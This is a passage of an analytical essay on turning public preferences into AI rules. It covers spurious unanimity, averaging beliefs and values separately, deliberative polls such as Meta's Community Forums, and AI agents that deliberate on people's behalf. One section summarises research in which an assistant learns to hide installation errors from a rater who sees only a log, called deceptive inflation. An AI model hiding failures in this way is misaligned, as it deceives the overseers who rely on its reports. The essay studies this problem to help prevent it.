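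OpenAI's study only partly meets this standard. It produces rules for an assistant, but infers them from preferences between answers, and participants neither negotiated nor approved the rules. CoVal records some of their reasons, then averages them. Anthropic's project comes closest, because people voted on rules and the selection favoured those that both opinion groups could accept. But voting on short statements is not negotiation, and all the participants lived in the United States, although people elsewhere also use the company's models.

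### Changes to the Model Spec since the survey

In September 2025, two weeks after publishing the study, OpenAI released a new Model Spec and credited the collective alignment process with several improvements. Its notes on the next three updates, in October and December 2025 and August 2026, don't mention another survey, and neither does its October 2026 note, as reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). In March 2026, OpenAI still described collective alignment as one of its ways of gathering public feedback, alongside feedback forms and public criticism. Staff from across the company approve the final changes.

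The October 2026 version of the Model Spec organises the rules around five values, including human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it also adds a default of following relevant social norms. This moves the document slightly closer to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, but social norms differ between countries, so a model must first determine whose norms are relevant.

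The new version also covers what a model should do when a user might want something different after learning more. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage under which the model should raise the relevant considerations but not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. OpenAI didn't give its survey participants that chance to reconsider in 2025.

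## People who agree or disagree because they know different things

Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back out. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give the first man a utility of 1 if he wins, 0 if nobody fights, and −5 if he loses and dies. The second man's utilities are the mirror image. A man with these utilities wants to fight if his chance of winning, p, satisfies

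p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) > 0,

which means a chance above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Each man puts his own chance at 85 per cent, so each expects to gain 0.10 by fighting.

A survey of the two men would find unanimous support for the duel. But their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 170 per cent, so at least one of them is badly wrong. Whoever wins, their utilities add up to 1 − 5 = −4, compared with 0 if they stay at home. They agree only because their disagreement about who will win cancels out their disagreement about who should. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the duel is good for them.

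*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for agreement between people whose beliefs and values both differ. It gives the example of a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. One group in the poor country expects the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and customs, and wants the old way of life to end. The other group expects only a little extra trade and wants the old way of life to survive. Both groups support the bridge, but whichever is right about its effects, the other will get something it didn't want.

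### Mongin's theorem

Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Mongin proved in 1995 that the argument fails when they don't. Suppose each person maximises expected utility using her own beliefs, the group does the same using a single set of beliefs, and the group follows every unanimous strict preference. If people differ enough in both beliefs and values, the group has to adopt one person's beliefs or one person's utilities. Under a stronger unanimity condition, no rule can meet all the requirements.

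The conflict in the duel arises because the two men hold incompatible beliefs about who will win. If both men count equally, the duel is worth −4 in total under any single belief about the winner, so the weighted sum ranks it below not fighting, even though both men want to fight. Adding up the 0.10 that each man expects would respect their choice, but that calculation gives each man an 85 per cent chance of killing the other, so the collective would have no coherent belief about the duel.

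Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, point out that the theorem also casts doubt on how economists judge institutions such as financial markets. Two traders may both want a deal because each is sure the other is wrong about the price.

### Averaging beliefs and values separately

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose respecting unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the collective must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the collective's utilities are a weighted sum of people's utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities. With equal weights, each man in the duel has a 50 per cent chance of winning and an expected utility of −2, so staying at home is better.

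The two sets of weights are separate, so a doctor's opinion could count for more than a patient's in estimating a drug's risks but count equally in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

One objection to averaging beliefs is that it can throw away information. In Mongin's example, with proportions I have added, 90 per cent of the balls in an urn are black and 10 per cent are white. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, then estimate the chance that they drew an even number of white balls between them, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, so she puts the chance at 10 per cent. If both people say 10 per cent, the average is also 10 per cent, but anyone who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white and the number is certainly even.

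Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, show that the restricted unanimity rule has the same problem. In their example, everyone thinks one option has a three-quarters chance of being better, so the rule endorses it. But any two people could discover that it is worse by sharing what they know.

Another problem with averaging people's probabilities is that the result depends on whether they are averaged before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose one person gives a drug a 90 per cent chance of working and another gives it 10 per cent. A trial then produces a result that is nine times more likely if the drug works than if it doesn't. Averaging their probabilities and then updating on the trial gives 90 per cent, but letting each person update first and then averaging gives 74 per cent. A geometric average of the odds gives 90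 per cent in either order.

Pivato and Tchouante conclude that beliefs and values need separate treatment, because beliefs are a problem of evidence and values a problem of ethics. They derive a weighted sum of utilities from a unanimity condition that leaves the collective's beliefs open. The condition applies only to gambles on events to which people give almost the same probability, whatever else they disagree about, such as the value of a digit far along in a decimal number. Separating beliefs from values seems the better approach for a preference model, since a fair way to weight groups' values may be a poor way to find out whether a drug works.

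*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a more permissive rule, which respects a unanimous choice if some single belief could justify it for everyone. The duel fails this test because no belief gives both men a chance above 83 per cent. The bridge might pass if the people who hope for an influx would still support it when they thought one unlikely. The reasoning is that tastes, unlike beliefs, can't be mistaken, so a trade based on different tastes is fine.

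Mongin is stricter and objects even when everyone knows what the bridge will do, if the two groups support it for different reasons. One group wants it to end the old way of life and puts up with the convenience it brings the poor, while the other wants the convenience and regrets losing the old way of life. This objection goes too far, because many political compromises look like this and nobody in this one is mistaken about what they will get.

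### Identical choices from different causes

Disagreement can be as misleading as agreement. Suppose people in two towns choose between two chatbot answers about back pain. Answer A recommends a fast painkiller with a serious side effect, and answer B recommends a slower one without that side effect.

| | Town split by values | Town split by knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Value of faster relief | 3 for 60% of people, 1 for 40% | 1 for everyone |
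| Cost of the side effect | 2 for everyone | 2 for everyone |
| Who knows about the side effect | Everyone | 40% of people |
| Gain people expect from A | +1 for 60%, −1 for 40% | +1 for 60%, −1 for 40% |
| Choices | 60 to 40 for A | 60 to 40 for A |
| True average gain from A | +0.2 | −1 |

A preference model fitted to either town's choices gives A the same lead over B. This is reasonable in the first town, where A has the higher average utility, but in the second town A is worse for everyone.

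Recording who gave which answer doesn't help tell the towns apart, because 60 per cent of people in each town consistently favour A. Measuring how strongly people feel doesn't help either, because people in both towns expect the same gains and losses. What people know is part of the hidden context, and in this case their choices don't reveal it.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a general proof of this limit. If two situations produce the same records but call for different actions, any method that relies only on the records will be wrong at least half the time in one of the situations. More records of the same kind don't help, but a reliable statement of what people want, or an experiment, can. In the example, telling a few people about the side effect and seeing whether they switch would be enough.

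In the three-group example, A loses its majority if even a tenth of Group 1 change their minds after learning of a flaw in A. If the whole group learns of the flaw and now ranks the options B, A, C, everyone prefers B to A. B still beats C, so B wins.

Weighting the original answers correctly by population would not have shown this, because weights of 55, 30 and 15 per cent exactly reproduce the uninformed majority for A. A survey with too few Group 1 members could have produced a majority for B, but only by accident, and the same sampling error would have given the wrong result if Group 1 had been right about A.

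### Raters who see only part of what a model did

In the two towns, the missing fact was about the world, but raters may also lack facts about the model they are judging. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log, from which the assistant can hide error messages.

Suppose the rater values a skipped installation at 0, a failure that the assistant reports at −5, and a failure that it hides at −8. When the log doesn't mention the installation, she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the assistant skipped it and a 20 per cent chance that it hid a failure. She therefore values what she sees at

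0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−8) = −1.6.

Training on her feedback favours hiding a failure over reporting it, even though she considers hiding it worse. That incentive would disappear only if she thought more than 62.5 per cent of such logs hid a failure.

A rater can also be too suspicious. If she assumes that silence means the assistant skipped the job, the assistant can learn to produce long logs that she doesn't want to read, just to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and the previous failure deceptive inflation. They prove that when the same behaviour always produces the same log, a model that scores best on such feedback but isn't actually the best must, ties aside, show at least one of these failures.

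Developers can partly correct for this if they know what the rater believes when she sees each log. In four simulated tests, standard training never led to the best behaviour. The correction did so three times, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. Some uncertainty can remain even with unlimited data. If a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, developers can't learn from the rater's feedback how differently she values the two cases.

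*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the rater believes happened. In an early experiment, raters watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If developers know that a rater made this mistake, they can treat her approval as approval of grasping the ball.

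Their method describes behaviour by its features. It assumes that a rater multiplies how much of each feature she believes is present by how much she likes that feature, then adds up the results. Developers can work out her values if her beliefs vary enough between examples. If she always believes that a neat answer is correct and an untidy one is wrong, developers can't tell from her ratings how much she likes neatness and how much she likes correctness. The researchers suggest using large AI models to represent raters' beliefs but have not tested this.

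Learning preferences would be harder with a global model, because beliefs differ between groups. Programmers may be suspicious of a log that shows no errors, while other people trust it. If the model's developers pool both groups' ratings, this difference in beliefs looks like a disagreement about values.

### Careless and unsettled answers

Some answers reflect neither values nor knowledge. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study chatbot users who occasionally have to choose between two answers. They suppose that a user picks model A's answer with probability

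½ + η × (μ − ½),

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.6 and the user is fully attentive, she picks A 60 per cent of the time. If μ is 1 and her attentiveness is 0.2, she also picks A 60 per cent of the time. So a 60 to 40 split could even hide unanimous agreement among people who were mostly clicking at random.

To separate the two explanations, Cai and Li compare answers from a stronger and a weaker model and keep the data from users who tend to prefer the stronger one. This filter could remove careless users, but also attentive ones who like the weaker model's style. Their main analysis assumes that μ is the same for everyone, and they suggest having engineers or language experts estimate it. They propose sorting users into clusters when the assumption fails, which requires knowing which differences between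 users are real.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which someone had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20 per cent of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The second case is more informative, since both reactions reflect something the person cares about.

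Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The less consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results. But someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so this filter may favour severe raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

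People can also appear to disagree because a question allows only one answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. Someone who knows both facts might accept either date, but a forced choice would record her as favouring one.

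The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. For 79 per cent of prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority. But participants accepted 65 per cent of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, the same would have been true of about 80 per cent of prompts. The study shows that people often accept several answers, which choosing a single winner conceals, but the 79 per cent figure doesn't show that different cultural perspectives are the reason.

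### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method for finding the better-informed answer when a minority knows something the majority doesn't, without identifying the experts. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

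One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65 per cent say yes and predict that 80 per cent will agree with them. The other 35 per cent say no, but they know that the mistake is common and predict that 70 per cent will say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 70 = 76.5 per cent. Only 65 per cent say yes, which is less than predicted, so the surprisingly popular answer is "no", which is correct.

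The method works because people who know the right answer often know the common mistake too, while people who make the mistake rarely suspect that they are missing something. In tests that included state capitals, medical diagnoses and art prices, it made about 21 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. It doesn't help if nobody in the sample knows the relevant fact.

The method suits questions of fact much better than questions of taste. Suppose 30 per cent of users like long answers and people guess that only 20 per cent do. Long answers are then surprisingly popular, but only because people misjudged one another's tastes. That is no reason to give long answers to the 70 per cent who prefer short ones. In the town split by knowledge, developers could use the method to check whether the painkiller has a serious side effect, but they would still have to ask people how much the side effect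 matters to them.

### Giving experts more weight

The more direct remedy is to give experts' answers more weight. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues ask how developers should balance experts' judgements against users', but leave the question open. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers. Men rated the answers less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them more emotionally aware than white participants did. So if most of the experts come from one group, giving them more weight also gives more weight to that group's reactions.

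The same thing happens with education. Suppose 30 per cent of a population went to university, and a test of expertise passes 40 per cent of graduates and 5 per cent of everyone else. If people who pass count three times, non-graduates' share of the total weight falls from 70 to 59 per cent. Surveys already tend to reach too few non-graduates, and this weighting would reduce their influence even in a representative sample.

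That loss of influence is hard to justify on questions of value. A pharmacist knows more than a builder about a painkiller's side effects, but not about how much the builder should mind being in pain at work. Developers can avoid much of the problem by giving experts extra weight only on the facts. In the two towns, they would rely on the informed people to establish that the side effect exists, then count everyone equally when weighing it against faster relief. This correctly selects A in the town split by values and B in the town split by knowledge.

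To do this, developers have to ask about facts and values separately. Most preference data record reactions to whole answers, which mix the two. Written explanations like those in Community Alignment could help, because someone who gives a false claim as her reason shows that her choice depends on it.

When experts decide what counts as a fact and what counts as a value, the division can also favour them. If doctors list a drug's side effects but not the day off work needed to collect it, patients never get to say how much that day matters. People with little formal education often know such facts best, and a test based on qualifications would miss what they know.

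## Polls that inform people before asking them

Pollsters can teach ordinary people some of what experts know instead of giving experts' answers more weight. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed a method for this, deliberative polling, in the late 1980s. Pollsters survey a random sample, then give the participants briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. The participants discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the original survey again. A control group answers the survey both times without taking part in between, which shows how far opinions would have shifted anyway.

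The second survey is meant to measure informed preferences directly, so that people no longer agree or disagree just because they know different things.

### The forum on virtual worlds

Meta has run several of these polls, which it calls Community Forums, with Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford. One in December 2022 was about how platforms should deal with bullying in members-only virtual spaces. More than 6,300 people in 32 countries took part in 23 languages, according to the lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll*, and a control group of similar size did not deliberate.

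Support for giving platform owners access to video from these spaces rose from 59 to 71 per cent. Support for requiring creators of spaces with repeated bullying to take a moderation course rose from 67 to 78 per cent. Participants were less keen on harsher penalties, and support for removing such spaces rose only from 39 to 43 per cent.

The percentages overstate how much opinion changed. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating for video access rose by less than half a point, from 6.81 to 7.25. A small shift can change the percentages a lot if many people start near the middle of the scale.

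The researchers combined the countries' results into one, weighted to represent the world's social media users outside China. This weighting makes sense for a company asking about its customers, but it gives less weight to countries where few people use social media and none to people who don't use it.

### Four countries discuss chatbots

In October 2023, participants in a forum deliberated on how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 people in control groups. YouGov weighted each national sample by characteristics such as age, gender and education. The researchers treat the forum as four independent deliberations, so they don't have to choose country weights, but they get four national results instead of a global one.

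The table shows the percentage of participants in favour of four proposals, before and after deliberation.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Use them if the user knows and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Design chatbots to be humanlike | 48 → 48 | 42 → 40 | 38 → 54 | 39 → 43 |
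| Draw on international organisations' views, even against local ones | 70 → 62 | 65 → 63 | 47 → 55 | 52 → 55 |

To separate the effect of the forum from other changes, the researchers calculated

effect = (participants' change) − (control group's change).

The American participants' average rating of using past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.97 points. The control group, which did not deliberate, had a drop of 0.37 points, more than a third as large, so the estimated effect of deliberation is −0.60 points.

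Of the 144 such estimates, for 36 proposals in four countries, 30 are statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven. Most opinions didn't change detectably more than the control group's, and in the United States only four did. Chang and colleagues argue that the stable opinions are informative too, because people kept them after hearing the arguments against them.

Some of the apparent changes of mind came from people who had no opinion at first. Helping them form one is useful, but it is different from changing an opinion they already held. In Germany, the share who wanted information chatbots to be predictable rose by 11.8 points, while the share answering "do not know" fell by 11.4 points and opposition hardly changed.

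### Whether the countries moved closer together

The countries moved closer together on some questions and further apart on others. On international organisations' views, the gap between the most and least favourable countries shrank from 23 points to 8. On humanlike chatbots, it grew from 10 points to 14 because Spain went from the least favourable country to the most favourable.

On the 26 proposals with available average ratings, the gap between the countries with the highest and lowest averages narrowed for 17 and widened for 9. The average gap fell from 1.05 to 0.97 points on the 0 to 10 scale. In the control groups, the average gap on 25 of the same proposals grew from 0.84 to 0.89. So deliberation may have brought the countries slightly closer, but nearly all of their disagreement remained.

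Participants also remained unequally informed. They answered five factual questions about chatbots before and after the forum, and the briefing materials contained all the answers. The average share of correct answers rose from 41 to 50 per cent in the United States, 36 to 48 in Germany and 35 to 45 in Spain, but only from 30 to 34 in Brazil. The gap between Americans and Brazilians grew from 11 points to 16. Calling the final answers informed preferences therefore overstates how much participants knew, especially when comparing countries.

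### Later forums

Meta's next forum, in October 2024, covered countries that surveys about AI often omit. Nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and another 1,033 were in control groups. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) again treats each country as a separate deliberation.

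In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in a forum with 503 people in India and the United States. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but more open to these if the agent needed approval before completing an action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, people in both countries preferred agents adapted to their culture, and wanted the agent to ask about their culture instead of guessing it from their location or language.

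The forums have continued in 2026. In June, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published a report on a forum about AI wearables, which had 319 participants in the United States and a control group.

### Estimating informed opinion from an ordinary survey

A deliberative poll takes up a weekend of each participant's time. A less demanding method is to run an ordinary survey that also measures how much people know. Researchers compare well-informed and poorly informed people with similar social characteristics, then estimate what everyone would choose if they knew as much as the best informed.

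A simple version of the regression is

P(support) = F(a + bX + cK + dXK),

where X is a social characteristic such as living in a city, K is knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and F turns the sum into a probability. The last term allows knowledge to affect each group differently. After fitting the formula, researchers set K to 1 for everyone, keep each person's X, and average the predictions.

Suppose half of a population is rural and half urban. Rural support for a policy falls steadily from 65 per cent among people who know nothing about it to 35 per cent among the best informed, while urban support rises steadily from 30 to 50 per cent. If knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 1, averages 0.4 in rural areas and 0.8 in cities, a poll would show 53 per cent support in rural areas and 46 per cent in cities, or 49.5 per cent overall. The estimate if everyone were fully informed is 42.5 per cent.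 This estimate still gives each group half the weight, whereas giving informed individuals extra weight would have given the cities more than half.

Larry Bartels applied this idea in 1996 to six US presidential elections, using interviewers' judgements of how well informed people were. He estimated that being fully informed would have changed a voter's probability of choosing a given candidate by about 10 percentage points on average. Many of these differences cancelled out in the total, but incumbents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters. In 1998 Scott Althaus used a similar method on policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies. He found that unequal knowledge can make the public look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others.

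The main objection is that knowledge may be correlated with differences the survey didn't measure. In the previous section's town split by values, everyone already knows about the painkiller's side effect, and 40 per cent choose the slower drug because they care less about fast relief. Suppose these people also do better on a general health quiz. The regression would attribute their choice to their knowledge and predict that a fully informed town would choose the slower drug, although information would change nobody's mind.

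Researchers can reduce this problem by including education, income and other characteristics in the regression, but they can't include what they haven't measured. They also have no independent record of people's interests to check the estimate against. Althaus (2010), in *The Impact of Information Effects*, writes that students of politics have tried and failed to tell when people's opinions might conflict with their interests.

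A deliberative poll gives better evidence about the effect of information because it informs people and then measures how their own answers change. But the regression can include people who are unwilling to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

### Who writes the briefing

Whoever writes the briefing can influence the result, just as the wording of the disability descriptions influenced the weight given to deafness. Meta chose the four countries and had a commercial interest in the questions about chatbots, but an outside advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and provided many of the experts. For the 2025 forum, the reviewers included the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

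After the virtual worlds forum, more than 80 per cent of participants considered the briefing balanced. This is some evidence against obvious bias, but participants can't easily notice an argument that nobody presented. Even if reviewers balance the arguments about each proposal, the sponsor can still decide which proposals are discussed.

In the chatbot forum, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country, by 4 to 9 percentage points. Participants may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or the materials may have favoured AI. Trying a chatbot may also have changed their views, since the share who had used one rose by 7 to 12 points. The published comparisons with the control groups cover the policy proposals but not opinions of AI's impact. A stronger test would randomly give participants one of two briefings, written by organisations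 with different views, and compare their final answers.

### Who comes and who talks

YouGov interviewed 16,344 people for the chatbot forum. A third were interested in taking part, and 39 per cent of those invited came. At that rate, if YouGov had invited everyone who was interested, about 13 per cent of the original sample would have taken part. The original sample wasn't random either, because YouGov draws on people who have chosen to join its online panels.

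Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative. They cite the similar ratings that participants and control groups gave before the forum in Brazil, Spain and the United States, where the groups differed significantly on only six proposals in total. In Germany, the groups differed on 13 of 36. The control groups also consisted of people who had said they were interested, so this comparison can't show whether participants resembled the two-thirds who weren't interested.

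People who work at weekends or look after children are likely to be underrepresented, and weighting by age and education won't fully correct for that. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that participatory methods could worsen existing inequalities, because their quality may depend on the social infrastructure available. Organisers can reduce the problem by offering payment, childcare and a choice of times.

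Some participants may also dominate the discussion. Stanford's software manages the queue of speakers and prompts people who haven't spoken. In the virtual worlds forum, 78 per cent of participants said the members of their group took part relatively equally. Equal speaking time doesn't guarantee equal influence, because people may defer to someone who sounds educated.

If educated participants had won everyone else over, the differences between education groups should have shrunk. In the chatbot forum, they mostly stayed about the same. This is weak evidence against domination, because the forum included very few people with little schooling. In Spain only about 1 per cent of participants, or four people, had no more than a primary education, and in the United States about 11 people did.

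### Speaking for people who were not informed

Even a perfect deliberative poll measures what the public would think after a weekend of discussion, which most people haven't had. Before the forum, 34 per cent of American participants wanted a chatbot to say that it was a bot every time it answered a question. Afterwards, only 19 per cent did. A company that follows the second figure may be giving its users what they would want after such a discussion rather than what they want now.

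Defenders of deliberative polling can reply that the control groups show everyone else's current opinion, so readers can see both results. They can add that if participants changed their minds because they learned something, the company can tell its users the same thing. The second argument works well when what they learned is a short fact, such as a drug's side effect, but less well when they changed their minds because they liked the others in their group or wanted to agree with them.

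The better choice also depends on what is being decided. A safety rule should reflect what people would want if they understood the risks, because they can't judge a risk they haven't heard of. For a matter of taste, such as how humanlike a chatbot sounds, there is less reason to prefer the opinion people would have after studying the subject.

### AI agents that deliberate for people

Nobody can attend a forum on every decision an AI company makes, and companies can't show the public all of their evidence. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending AI agents in people's place. An agent interviews a person about a topic, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other people's agents. After each round of messages, a separate AI system revises a draft policy.

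In early tests, simulated people wrote rules for governing large groups of AI agents. They agreed too easily, and each discussion ended at the earliest possible round because nobody objected. The researchers, from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, then made conflict unavoidable by having the simulated people divide a fixed budget among four priorities.

In a test of this version, 746 people in the United States each tried three processes in random order: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system. Participants rated the first two about equally fair, and both fairer than the single system.

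Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and taking part directly, and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. The 68 per cent figure matches results from a questionnaire that people filled in after each process. On the study's other two measures of satisfaction, agents closed about 58 and 40 per cent of the gap.

Participants in the direct discussion talked only with AI agents, so the study doesn't compare sending an agent with joining a human forum like Meta's. When asked to imagine a discussion with other people, participants split evenly between preferring that and preferring to send an agent. They changed their own budgets by 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them and by 15.4 when they took part directly, possibly because those who sent an agent had less opportunity to reconsider.

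### Instructions that give an agent more influence

To find out what makes an agent influential, the researchers ran 5,947 deliberations with simulated people and randomly varied the agents' instructions. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched the one each simulated person wanted, using the same formula as the representativeness index for surveys.

Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Asking for specific amounts and speaking later in each round also increased their influence. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the others, and those based on Mistral Large had less. Instructions to argue more analytically made no significant difference. With so many deliberations, even small effects can be statistically significant, but these could add up across many decisions.

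Two people with equally strong preferences would have unequal influence if only one knew how to instruct an agent or could afford a better model. These differences amount to accidental group weights. If everyone learned to ask for long, uncompromising messages, the advantage might disappear, but the agents would be less likely to reach a compromise. Participants already had a reason to choose such agents, since people with less cooperative ones were keener to send an agent instead of taking part themselves. Eighty per cent of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

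Organisers could give every agent the same model and message length, and rotate the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets, which let each agent choose when to speak but limit how many times it can. They haven't tested whether this makes influence more equal.

### Deliberating about secrets

Agents might also discuss information that a company or government can't release, such as the misuse records that were available to OpenAI's internal reviewers but not to its survey participants. An agent could read the evidence in a secure system, argue for the person it represents, and disclose only the resulting policy. Anthis and colleagues proposed this use but didn't test it.

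To stand in for a person in such a poll, an agent would have to predict how she would react to facts she has never seen, which is much harder than repeating what she said in an interview. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested something similar using a real deliberative poll, held in South Korea in 2017, on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 agents from participants' first survey answers and had them read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debate. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed. Debating didn't consistently bring them closer to the real panel than having each agent reason alone.

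An agent that interviews someone may do better than one built from survey records. Most people in the American study thought their agents represented them accurately, but they were judging arguments about views they had already expressed. If an agent were responding to secret evidence, the person it represents would be unable to check whether it had responded as they would.

Researchers could test this with information that isn't secret. They could show the agent a fact, record how its position changes, then tell the person the same fact and see whether her position changes in the same way. Even if agents passed, the company would control which secrets they saw, so an independent auditor would have to check that it hadn't left out the inconvenient ones.
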